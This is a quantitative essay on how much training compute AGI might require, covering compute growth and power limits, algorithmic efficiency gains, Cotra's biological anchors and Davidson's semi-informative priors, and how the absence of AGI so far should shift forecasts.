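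Better chips can continue to help for longer, but they are the smallest of the three contributions. Buyers care about price-performance, or how much computation a dollar buys, and this improves more slowly than speed if faster chips also cost more. Faster chips do seem to have cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware cost of the largest run's computing cluster has grown by about 3x a year, much faster than the number of chips, although the two figures cover somewhat different sets of models.

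Higher spending has therefore been the main cause of the growth in training compute, and spending started low. In 2018, OpenAI thought that the hardware used for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy. By 2025, companies were building clusters that cost around $10 billion. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost of one cluster to $10 trillion.

### What is feasible by 2030

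In a 2024 study, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030 if somebody were willing to pay for it. Its central answer is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 and 400 times as much as Grok 4. The study looks at four possible constraints:

| Constraint | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, using data centres across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
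| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the unavoidable delay as data passes through a network. A larger model needs more steps that must happen one after another, so at some point extra chips stop making training faster.

Power is likely to be the first limit, followed by chips. Llama's training cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expects better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs to reduce the power needed per FLOP by a factor of 24. The run would still need about 6 gigawatts, close to a third of what all US data centres were using when Epoch's study came out. New gas or solar plants could supply it, though a developer would have to order them three to five years ahead.

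Epoch AI's more recent projection, from 2025, focuses on spending. In the median scenario, training compute keeps growing 4.6x a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. The cost then rises by only 20% a year because power and chips are scarce. The cost levels off at $30 billion in a pessimistic scenario and reaches $1 trillion in an optimistic one. Epoch AI originally assumed higher spending in the median and optimistic scenarios, but lowered it because the projected runs would together have needed an unreasonable amount of power.

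The world's stock of AI chips also limits how large a single training run can be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of AI chips grows by 1.35x a year and their efficiency by 1.65x, so total capacity grows by about 2.25x. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew by 2.6x in a year. Training runs have been growing by more than 4x a year, so the largest run has been taking a growing share of the total.

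The largest training run can keep growing faster than the world's AI computing capacity for a while, because it still uses a small share of that capacity. At a third of their maximum speed, 12 million H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, roughly 250 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest run grew by 4.4x a year and the world's capacity by 2.25x to 2.6x, the run would need every AI chip on Earth for a full year within eight to eleven years. It would then use between 10^32 and 3 × 10^33 FLOP. After that, it could grow no faster than the world's capacity.

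### Supply and requirement

All of these figures measure supply, the amount of compute that developers could afford and knew how to use. The training requirement is a different quantity, which depends on how hard it is to produce general intelligence by training. Growth in supply is therefore not evidence of how large the requirement is.

We can use Bayes' rule to compare the hypothesis that AGI needs 10^28 FLOP with the hypothesis that it needs 10^40. OpenAI describes how training compute grew in the 2010s. Before 2012, researchers rarely used graphics chips for machine learning. They then trained on up to eight at a time, later on 10 to 100, and after 2016 they found ways to spread one training run over many more. Companies paid for the extra chips. None of these steps depended on whether AGI was five or seventeen orders of magnitude away, so the growth was about equally probable under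 both hypotheses. Its Bayes factor is close to 1, and it should barely change the odds between them.

The growth in training compute bears indirectly on how much compute AGI would require, because companies might have stopped paying for larger runs if those runs had not produced better systems. But then the better systems are the evidence, and the growth in compute only reflects them.

The size of the increase in training compute does not show how much compute AGI requires, but sceptics and optimists can both treat it as if it did. A sceptic impressed by a millionfold increase may feel that it must have covered a good part of any reasonable distance, so the remaining distance must be enormous. An optimist may feel that a field growing this fast must be close to its goal.

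### What 10^40 FLOP would take

The same confusion can make 10^40 FLOP look like only a matter of patience. Training compute grew by seven orders of magnitude in one decade, and at that rate another 17 would take only a few more. Doubling every six months from GPT-3's level would reach 10^40 FLOP around 2047. More recent figures give a similar date. Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is 13.3 orders of magnitude below 10^40. If the largest run kept growing by 4.4x a year, or 0.64 orders of magnitude, it would reach 10^40 FLOP in about 21 years, around 2046.

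Such extrapolations have failed before. If the tenfold annual growth that OpenAI reported had continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used about 10^31 FLOP, more than 10,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Within months of OpenAI's report, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that runs would quickly become unaffordable at that pace. OpenAI itself wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, that physics would limit their efficiency, and that past trends could not show how long the growth would last.

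Today's slower trend would also become too expensive to sustain. If the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030 and the price continues to triple every year, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, in 2036. By then, training runs growing at 4.6x a year would have reached about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, still nearly seven orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap with faster chips alone, at their recent improvement rate of 1.41x a year, would take another 45 years.

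Energy is an even harder limit, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and draws 1,700 watts once we include cooling and supporting equipment, according to Epoch AI. That is 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule if the chip always works at full speed. At that rate:

10^40 FLOP ÷ (6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule) ≈ 1.7 × 10^28 joules

The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules of energy a year, counting all fuels as well as electricity. A training run of 10^40 FLOP would use as much energy as the world does in about 28 million years. US power stations, which produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, would need about a billion years to supply it. Real training runs use well under half of a chip's maximum speed, so the true figures would be higher.

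Chips will become more efficient, but probably not by enough. Epoch AI finds that the computation they perform per watt has improved by 1.28x a year since 2010. At that rate, it would take about 70 years before the run needed only as much energy as the world now uses in a year. Chips would reach a physical limit before then. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. With Erdil's figure of 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, even a computer operating at this limit would need between 5 and 50 years of the world's present energy use for 10^40 FLOP. Using less would require a computer that largely avoids erasing bits.

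Smaller requirements would be much easier to meet. On today's chips, 10^30 FLOP would take about as much energy as the world uses in a day. Cotra's overall median of around 10^35 FLOP would take nearly 300 years of world energy use. That is out of reach now but would become conceivable if chips improved a thousandfold.

If AGI needs 10^40 physical FLOP, nobody will build it just by making training runs larger, but the estimate could still be correct. Arguing that the requirement must be lower because the world could never afford 10^40 FLOP assumes that AGI has to be affordable, and nothing guarantees that. However, Cotra's estimates are for 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms could reduce the physical computation required.

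## How better algorithms change the requirement

The compute needed to train a system depends on the algorithms used, so "10^40 FLOP with 2020 methods" and "10^40 FLOP with today's methods" are different claims. If methods have become 1,000 times as efficient since 2020, a system that needed 10^40 FLOP then needs 10^37 now. By the same ratio, if a system needs 10^40 FLOP with today's methods, it would have needed 10^43 with 2020 methods.

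Forecasters keep track of this with effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the base year

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute the old methods would need to match the new ones (Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*). In an early example, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

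A forecaster can hold the requirement fixed in 2020 FLOP and let effective compute grow towards it, or divide the requirement by the efficiency gain and compare the result with physical compute. Both methods give the same date.

### Cotra's assumptions

Cotra assumed a steady rate of progress for each anchor and a limit on the total improvement possible after 2020:

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
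|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The evolution anchor therefore falls from 10^41 FLOP to no lower than 10^36. At one halving every two years, that takes about 33 years.

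Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's study of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured how much compute a series of image classifiers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as much arithmetic per pass. The compute needed halved about every 16 months.

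Cotra chose slower rates than this, for reasons that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Researchers could directly improve their ImageNet results, but they can't do that for a transformative model because none exists yet. Any gains would have to carry over from other tasks, and might require separate progress in vision, language and motor control. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and that she expected many readers to change her numbers.

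Hernandez and Brown thought that 44-fold might greatly understate progress in image classification, because it leaves out the gains that made AlexNet possible. Gains like these go unmeasured because when researchers achieve something new, nobody trains the older method at the scale it would have needed to do the same. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a program that learned Atari games, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. They also found faster progress in machine translation, where a 2017 network matched a 2014 one with 61 times less compute.

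AlexNet's accuracy was also an easy target by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that easy targets make algorithmic gains look small, because older methods can reach them with a little more compute. An older method might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard target, so better algorithms would appear to explain almost all of the progress.

### Later estimates

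Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Algorithmic progress is measured by how fast effective parameters and effective data grow. Both grow exponentially, even when the actual numbers stay the same. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of about 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, with halving times of 6 and 7.5 months.

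A newer estimate puts progress in algorithms and data at about 6x a year, roughly twice the earlier figure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. To separate better methods from more compute, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so the comparison shows how much capability extra compute adds. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms and data. The estimate ranges from 1x (no progress) to 50x, mostly because the families give different results. The Llama 2 models imply 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20x, and the researchers do not know why they differ.

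The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. The median improvement across levels is 16x a year, and an average using weights chosen by judgment is 60x.

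Catch-up progress is a poor guide to how fast the requirement for the first AGI is falling. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an example from Epoch AI, a distilled language model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a big efficiency gain. But the larger model has to exist already, so nobody can distil the first AGI from an earlier one.

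Epoch AI's overall best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out. Much of the gain probably comes from better data, so the term "algorithmic progress" is loose. Epoch AI also takes seriously Parker Whitfill's argument that the 2024 study's method wrongly treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this could make the estimated rate much lower or higher.

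### Restating 10^40 in today's FLOP

Six years of progress since 2020 would change a requirement of 10^40 FLOP as follows:

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over six years | Requirement in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (Cotra's rate for the evolution anchor) | 8 | 1.3 × 10^39 |
| 1.7x (ImageNet, 2012–2019) | 23 | 4 × 10^38 |
| 3x (language models, 2012–2023) | 729 | 1.4 × 10^37 |
| 6x (combined benchmarks) | 47,000 | 2 × 10^35 |
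| 10x (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1,000,000 | 10^34 |

After six years, the estimates of 3x and 6x a year differ by a factor of 64. On today's chips, a 10^40 requirement would take 28 million years of the world's energy use. Six years of progress would cut that to about 38,000 years at the 3x rate and about 600 years at the 6x rate.

The same rates of algorithmic improvement apply to the compute used to train existing models. Grok 4 came out about five years after GPT-3, so matching its training run with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^29 FLOP if algorithms improved 3x a year, or 4 × 10^30 if they improved 6x a year. That leaves it 10.9 or 9.4 orders of magnitude short of 10^40, compared with 13.3 before adjusting for better algorithms.

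Cotra allowed the evolution anchor a 100,000-fold improvement over the rest of the century. Six years of progress at 6x a year would use up nearly half of that, and six years at 10x a year would produce ten times the full amount. Either her limit was too low or these rates do not apply to that anchor. There may still be a limit, and conventional computer science offers a precedent. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) finds that researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s, but that the rate fell in later decades, possibly because some algorithms were already as good as theory allows.

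### Gains that depend on scale

These conversions all assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in small and huge training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could account for less than a 100-fold efficiency gain at small scale, whereas the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had implied a 22,000-fold gain.

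Gundlach's team attributes most of the difference to scale. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In their experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The team extrapolates this advantage to 352-fold at compute levels typical of 2023. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to 3,360-fold.

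A requirement stated in 2020 algorithms already includes the gain from the transformer, which dates from 2017 and was used in GPT-3, so that gain cannot lower the requirement a second time. Dividing 3,360 by 352 to remove it leaves only about a tenfold gain by 2023, and some of the smaller improvements in that figure also predate 2020. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how the rate of improvement depends on the baseline with a projection in which the same sequence of models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

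The tenfold figure probably understates total progress since 2020 because it leaves out post-training and most improvements in data. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, released in 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year. This is only one pair of models and one benchmark, but it fits a gain of 3x a year better than 10x.

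The gain at 10^40 FLOP is much harder to estimate. Gundlach's team ran small experiments, and Epoch AI objects that their conclusions about large models extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Reaching 10^40 would require extrapolating across roughly 17 more. If the advantage of today's methods keeps growing with scale, they could save far more at 10^40 than the table suggests. The advantage could also level off, or the methods could stop working.

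### Why the forecast dates moved

In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extension of Cotra's model. He used her method to set the compute requirement (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025), but also modelled how AI systems would speed up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch AI's data in 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but it had grown 10.7x a year. Physical compute contributed a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3, compared with the roughly 1.3 they had expected from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the forecast's shortfall. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model gives a date of 2030 with the corrected numbers.

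In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says Cotra's forecast came out too late mainly because she assumed slow algorithmic progress. He thinks correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. He also endorses Marius Hobbhahn's earlier criticism that Cotra should have used distributions rather than single values for quantities like this one. Partly because she used single values, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

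But besides raising the growth rate, Crox had lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That judgment is a different kind of evidence from a trend in efficiency. Faster growth alone moved the model's central date for automating the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034, so Alexander's summary overstates how much the growth rate contributed to the move to 2030.

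A simple calculation shows what the growth rate does by itself. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, and ignoring any speed-up from AI research by AI systems:

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Date at 3.6x a year | Date at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^35 FLOP | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10^40 FLOP | 2050 | 2036 |

Faster growth in effective compute makes the projected date for meeting each requirement 10 to 14 years earlier, but it does not make a requirement of 10^35 FLOP more probable than one of 10^40. The 2036 date assumes that physical compute keeps growing by 3.6x a year, to more than 10^32 FLOP, which is doubtful given the limits on money and power.

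### Whether the gains carry over to evolution

The efficiency estimates come from language models and image classifiers, while the 10^41 figure describes natural selection acting on huge populations of animals. One improvement that Gundlach's team studied, a better way to divide compute between a model's parameters and its training text, would not help with simulating evolution. If none of the measured gains carry over, the evolution anchor stays at 10^41 FLOP rather than falling to 10^37 or 10^35.

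One reply is that nobody has to imitate evolution. If ordinary training reaches AGI with less compute, then the requirement is the compute that ordinary training needs. This reply assumes that the evolution hypothesis is wrong. Someone who believes that AGI needs a search on the scale of evolution can accept the ImageNet result and still doubt that we can learn much about AGI from it.

Hernandez and Brown left open whether the gains would carry over to other tasks. They credited the 44-fold gain mainly to techniques that are not specific to images, such as networks with fewer connections and better ways of passing signals between layers, which is some reason to expect gains elsewhere. But they had only measured tasks that had attracted heavy investment and shown clear progress, and they thought the same techniques might help little with some kinds of reasoning.

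Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is closer to evolution. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dorner, who found that the number of trials needed to reach a given score in Atari games and simulated physics tasks halved every 5 to 18 months. Needing fewer trials would be especially useful if each one required simulating a world. But these tasks are narrow. A method that learns more from each trial may also do more computation per trial, so total FLOP could fall by less than the number of trials.

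Forecasters can allow for algorithmic progress that only partly carries over from one domain to another. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a "domain transfer multiplier" to adjust the rate of progress measured in computer vision before applying it to transformative models. If half of the gain carries over, measured in orders of magnitude, six years of progress at 3x a year lowers a requirement of 10^40 FLOP to about 4 × 10^38, and six years at 6x a year lowers it to about 5 × 10^37.

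Cotra gave the evolution anchor one of the fastest rates of improvement and the highest limit on total improvement. This makes sense if a wasteful process leaves the most room to reduce compute. But those reductions would come from designing a better evolutionary search, and progress in language models is weak evidence of how quickly researchers could find them. The measured rates apply more directly to the long-horizon network estimate of 10^38 FLOP, which already assumes that ordinary training works.

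## What the absence of AGI so far implies

No training run up to GPT-3's size produced AGI, and neither did the larger runs up to Grok 4. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much this should shift a probability distribution over the training compute required for AGI, if we assume that any run exceeding the requirement would have produced AGI. This assumption is doubtful, but it simplifies the calculation, and we can relax it afterwards.

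### The update from failure alone

Let c be the largest amount of compute that anyone has tried, and F(c) the prior probability that the requirement is below c. If the requirement is above c, failure was certain. If it is below c, failure was impossible. The overall probability of failure was therefore 1 − F(c), and for any range of requirements above c, Bayes' rule gives:

probability after failure = probability before ÷ (1 − F(c))

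The probability below c drops to zero, and the probability of every range above c grows by the same factor. If F(c) was 20%, a range that had a 10% probability now has 12.5%.

Sceptics who take the failure to reach AGI so far as a sign of an enormous compute requirement are partly right, because it does make a requirement near 10^40 FLOP more probable. But it makes a requirement near 10^30 FLOP more probable in the same proportion. GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would fall short of either requirement, so its failure to be AGI gives a Bayes factor of 1 between them. Someone who thought 10^30 twice as probable as 10^40 before GPT-3 should still think so afterwards.

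For example, a log-uniform prior could run from 10^17 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run in 2010, to 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's figure for evolution. Each of the 24 orders of magnitude would then start with 1/24 of the probability.

| Largest run so far (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude ruled out | Probability of 10^38 to 10^41 | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 (2010) | 0 | 12.5% | 10^29 |
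| 10^23.5 (GPT-3, 2020) | 6.5 | 17% | 10^32.3 |
| 10^26.7 (Grok 4, 2025) | 9.7 | 21% | 10^33.9 |

Each time the largest training run grows by an order of magnitude without producing AGI, the median estimate of the compute required rises by half an order. The gap between them therefore shrinks, from 12 orders of magnitude in 2010 to about 7 in 2025. With this prior, a forecaster who sees runs fail should conclude that AGI needs more compute than they had thought, but also that developers are closer to having enough. Runs would have to keep failing up to 10^35 FLOP before failure alone put half of the probability on the top three orders of magnitude.

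### Forecasters who expected little from small runs

The size of the update depends entirely on F(c), and for a prior like Cotra's the update was tiny in 2020. Only her lifetime anchor, which has a weight of 5%, has a median within four orders of magnitude of GPT-3's compute. Suppose a prior like hers puts 5% probability on requirements below 10^23.5 FLOP, which is probably too high. Failure to reach AGI with that much compute then multiplies the probability of all higher requirements by 1.05, and the roughly 30% she gives to requirements above 10^38 FLOP becomes 31.6%.

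*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, is an even clearer case. It uses Cotra's distribution to set a central requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. No training run so far has come close to the lower end, so if we treat that range as a firm limit, the absence of AGI so far gives us no reason to revise the distribution.

The absence of AGI so far matters most to people who expected it by now. Cotra described to Filan an older tradition that expected AGI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap. If someone in that tradition had put 80% probability on AGI needing less than 10^23.5 FLOP of training compute and 2% on it needing between 10^38 and 10^41, ruling out the lower range would multiply the 2% by five, to 10%. They would have good reason to be shaken, but their probability for 10^25 FLOP would also rise fivefold.

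Later failures are stronger evidence if we measure training runs in effective compute. Matching Grok 4's training run with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^29 or 4 × 10^30 FLOP, depending on how fast algorithms improved. Under the log-uniform prior, its failure to reach AGI raises the probability that AGI requires 10^38 to 10^41 FLOP to 25% or 29%. At the higher figure, the run also tested most of Cotra's lifetime anchor, nearly half of her short-horizon network anchor, and the lower tails of other anchors. If these make up 20% of her distribution, her 30% probability for requirements above 10^38 FLOP rises to 37.5%, whereas the failures up to 2020 had almost no effect on it.

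### An even spread between two limits

Two commenters on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* disagreed about whether a log-uniform prior makes sense. The critic asked what would change if the estimate for brute-force evolution were 10^60 FLOP instead of 10^43, and argued that if nothing would, the estimate was irrelevant to the argument. The defender replied that the higher estimate would lower the probability of every order of magnitude below it, from about 5% each with 20 orders between current runs and the upper limit to about 2.5% each with 40.

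The defender's general rule was that if we know only that 10^43 FLOP would be enough and 10^23 would not, we should guess a 50% chance that 10^33 would be enough. The next four orders of magnitude then get 4/20, or 20%. The defender did not think anyone should stop at this single consideration, but still considered the resulting estimate better than most communities' estimates.

The critic answered that computer science has easy counterexamples, in which we know both a naive method and the best possible one. Sorting 20 items by trying every possible order could take more than 10^18 attempts, while a good method needs fewer than 100 comparisons. A guess halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, about 10^10, would be far too high. The defender replied that knowing about a better method is additional evidence, and that the rule is for people who lack such evidence. In the defender's experience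 with problems such as those on graphs, finding a very slow algorithm is often an important sign that a problem is solvable, and savings like the one from 10^40 to 10^30 are routine.

The critic's more serious objection is that the limit applies to evolutionary search and does not constrain neural networks. Brute-force evolution has far less than a 20% chance of producing AGI with four more orders of magnitude of compute. Scaled-up neural networks might have a real chance, but they might also level off and not reach AGI at any size. It is hard to see why their chances should depend on how much compute evolutionary search would need.

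The distribution describes the compute requirement for any available method, including evolutionary search. If 10^43 FLOP is enough for evolution, the requirement cannot be higher, even if neural networks level off. But the critic's scenario is a good reason not to spread the probability evenly, because if neural networks level off, the requirement is probably near the upper limit. Suppose we give this a 30% chance, place that 30% between 10^38 and 10^43, and spread the other 70% evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10^23 to 10^43. The range from 10^23 to 10^27 then gets 14% instead of 20%, and the range from 10^38 to 10^43 gets 47.5% instead of 25%. The failures up to 10^23 are not evidence for either distribution over the other, because the two differ only about amounts of compute that nobody had tried.

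The defender did not think the even spread always applies either. For limits as far apart as 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100) operations, the defender would guess a median near 2^(2^50), whereas an even spread over the logarithm gives about 2^(2^99). The defender also said that an unknown number is much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31, although a log-uniform prior covering both ranges would make them equally likely. Both remarks suggest a distribution that thins out towards very large values, even on a logarithmic axis.

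### Treating growth in compute as a series of trials

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) sets out a different way to learn from failure, one that needs no upper limit. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI.

Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional tool for such cases. After n failed trials and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), as if we had seen one "virtual" success and one virtual failure before starting. If each year of research is a trial, the 64 failures by 2020 imply a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is far too optimistic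 for such an ambitious project.

Davidson replaces Laplace's rule with a more general formula:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (1/first-trial probability + failures ÷ virtual successes)

The first-trial probability is the estimated chance of success before anyone has tried. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower that estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials then fail. The chance that the next trial succeeds falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly uses 1.

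The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the results and is the hardest to justify. For a year of research, Davidson favours a value between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice. He bases this mainly on how often ambitious scientific fields reach their goals within a few decades, and partly on how rarely technologies transform society.

Davidson then redefines a trial as a percentage increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Percentages suit someone whose uncertainty spans many orders of magnitude, because they treat each doubling as equally promising in advance. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, explains how he matches these trials to years. He assumes that the number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4% a year, and he estimates from the ImageNet results that 1% more research effort is worth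 about 5% more compute. A 20% increase in compute therefore counts as one trial, with the same first-trial probability as a year, 1/300. An order of magnitude contains about 12.6 such increases, so the first order of magnitude has roughly a 1 in 25 chance of producing AGI.

He also uses biology to set the prior in three ways. His lifetime anchor gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run reaches 10^24 FLOP. His evolution anchor gives a 50% chance by 10^41 FLOP and rules out success below 10^21 FLOP, about what a brain performs in two weeks, because developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to find its bugs. The third prior is log-uniform from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, with 20% of the probability set aside for higher requirements.

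These are the resulting chances of AGI by 2036, for two assumptions about how much the largest training run would cost by then:

| Basis for the prior | $100 million run | $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort compared with compute | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Davidson's central estimate using compute is 15%. After combining it with estimates based on years and on researchers, and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he gets 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

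The log-uniform row comes from applying the formula for failure. With 20% set aside for requirements above 10^41, each of the 20 orders of magnitude below that starts with 4%. By Davidson's count, GPT-3 had ruled out 2.7 of them, or 10.8% of the total probability, so each remaining order rises to about 4.5%. The $100 million scenario covers another 3.3 orders, which gives 15%. The 20% set aside also rises, to about 22%.

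Davidson regarded $100 million as a conservative assumption, and compute has grown much faster than it implied. He expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036, so $100 million would buy about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used nearly that much in 2025, eleven years ahead of the scenario. His four methods gave a 7% to 15% chance of AGI along the way. The absence of AGI was therefore more likely than not under all of them, and it should change their relative weights by about a tenth at most.

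The same arithmetic supports Davidson's main conclusion, that the lack of AGI by 2020 tends to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below 15% but cannot by itself justify a figure below 5%. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, for example, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/1064. Someone whose figure for 2036 is below 5% must either have expected AGI to be extremely hard before research began or be relying on evidence that Davidson's method leaves out, such as how far current systems are from AGI.

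The failure to develop AGI so far also raises the probability that AGI is impossible, and again the size of the effect depends on earlier expectations. Davidson considers someone who initially assigns a 20% probability to AGI being impossible and treats each year as a trial. By 2020, that probability has risen to 23% if the first-trial probability was 1/300, but to 67% if it was 1/10. He takes the 67% result as a reason to reject first-trial probabilities as high as 1/10.

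### Whether failure brings AGI closer

Davidson's formula and the bounded log-uniform prior lead to opposite conclusions about the next order of magnitude. To compare them, suppose that both start at 10^17 FLOP and give the first order of magnitude a 1/24 chance, which is close to Davidson's central value. Suppose also that his formula uses one virtual success. The table also shows how many orders of magnitude separate the largest run from the median requirement.

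| Largest run so far (FLOP) | Next order, log-uniform | Distance to median | Next order, Davidson's formula | Distance to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1/24 | 12 | 1/24 | 23 |
| 10^23.5 | 1/17.5 | 8.8 | 1/30.5 | 29.5 |
| 10^26.7 | 1/14.3 | 7.2 | 1/33.7 | 32.7 |

Under the log-uniform prior, 6.5 orders of magnitude of training compute without AGI raise the chance that the next order will produce it from 4.2% to 5.7%. Under Davidson's formula, they lower that chance to 3.3%, or to 2.7% with half a virtual success. In the 3.3% case, the median requirement rises from 10^40 to 10^53 FLOP, an increase of 13 orders while training runs grew by 6.5. This is the closest that the absence of AGI alone comes to proving the sceptic right that AGI needs very large amounts of training compute.

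Both approaches use Bayes' rule, but they start from different distributions over the requirement. Davidson's formula implies one, and failure multiplies every part of it above c by the same factor, as before. After GPT-3, that factor is 1.28, which raises the probability of 10^38 to 10^41 from 3.3% to 4.3%, and the probability of more than 10^41 from 49% to 63%. Davidson's distribution has a long tail, with nearly half of its probability above 10^41 before any failure. The log-uniform prior has an upper limit, so failure concentrates all of its probability between c and that limit.

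The choice between them therefore depends on whether we believe in an upper limit. Davidson says that his formula is unsuitable for someone who does. Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI needs more than 10^20 FLOP and is 90% confident that it needs less than 10^40. To match those beliefs, his long-tailed formula has to put more than half of the probability below 10^23 and more than three-quarters below 10^29. Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution for such a forecaster. Anyone who accepts evolution's total as a likely upper bound should therefore use one, and under that distribution failures so far modestly raise the chance that the next order of magnitude will be enough.

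A firm limit also has a problem, though a distant one. If runs reached 10^40 FLOP without producing AGI, the bounded prior would imply that the next order of magnitude was certain to succeed, whereas a sensible forecaster would start to doubt the limit. Davidson objects to normal distributions over the date of AGI for a similar reason: after 500 years of failed effort, nobody should grow more confident each year that AGI is about to arrive. Assigning some probability to requirements above the limit, as he does with his 20%, lets doubt about the limit grow gradually.

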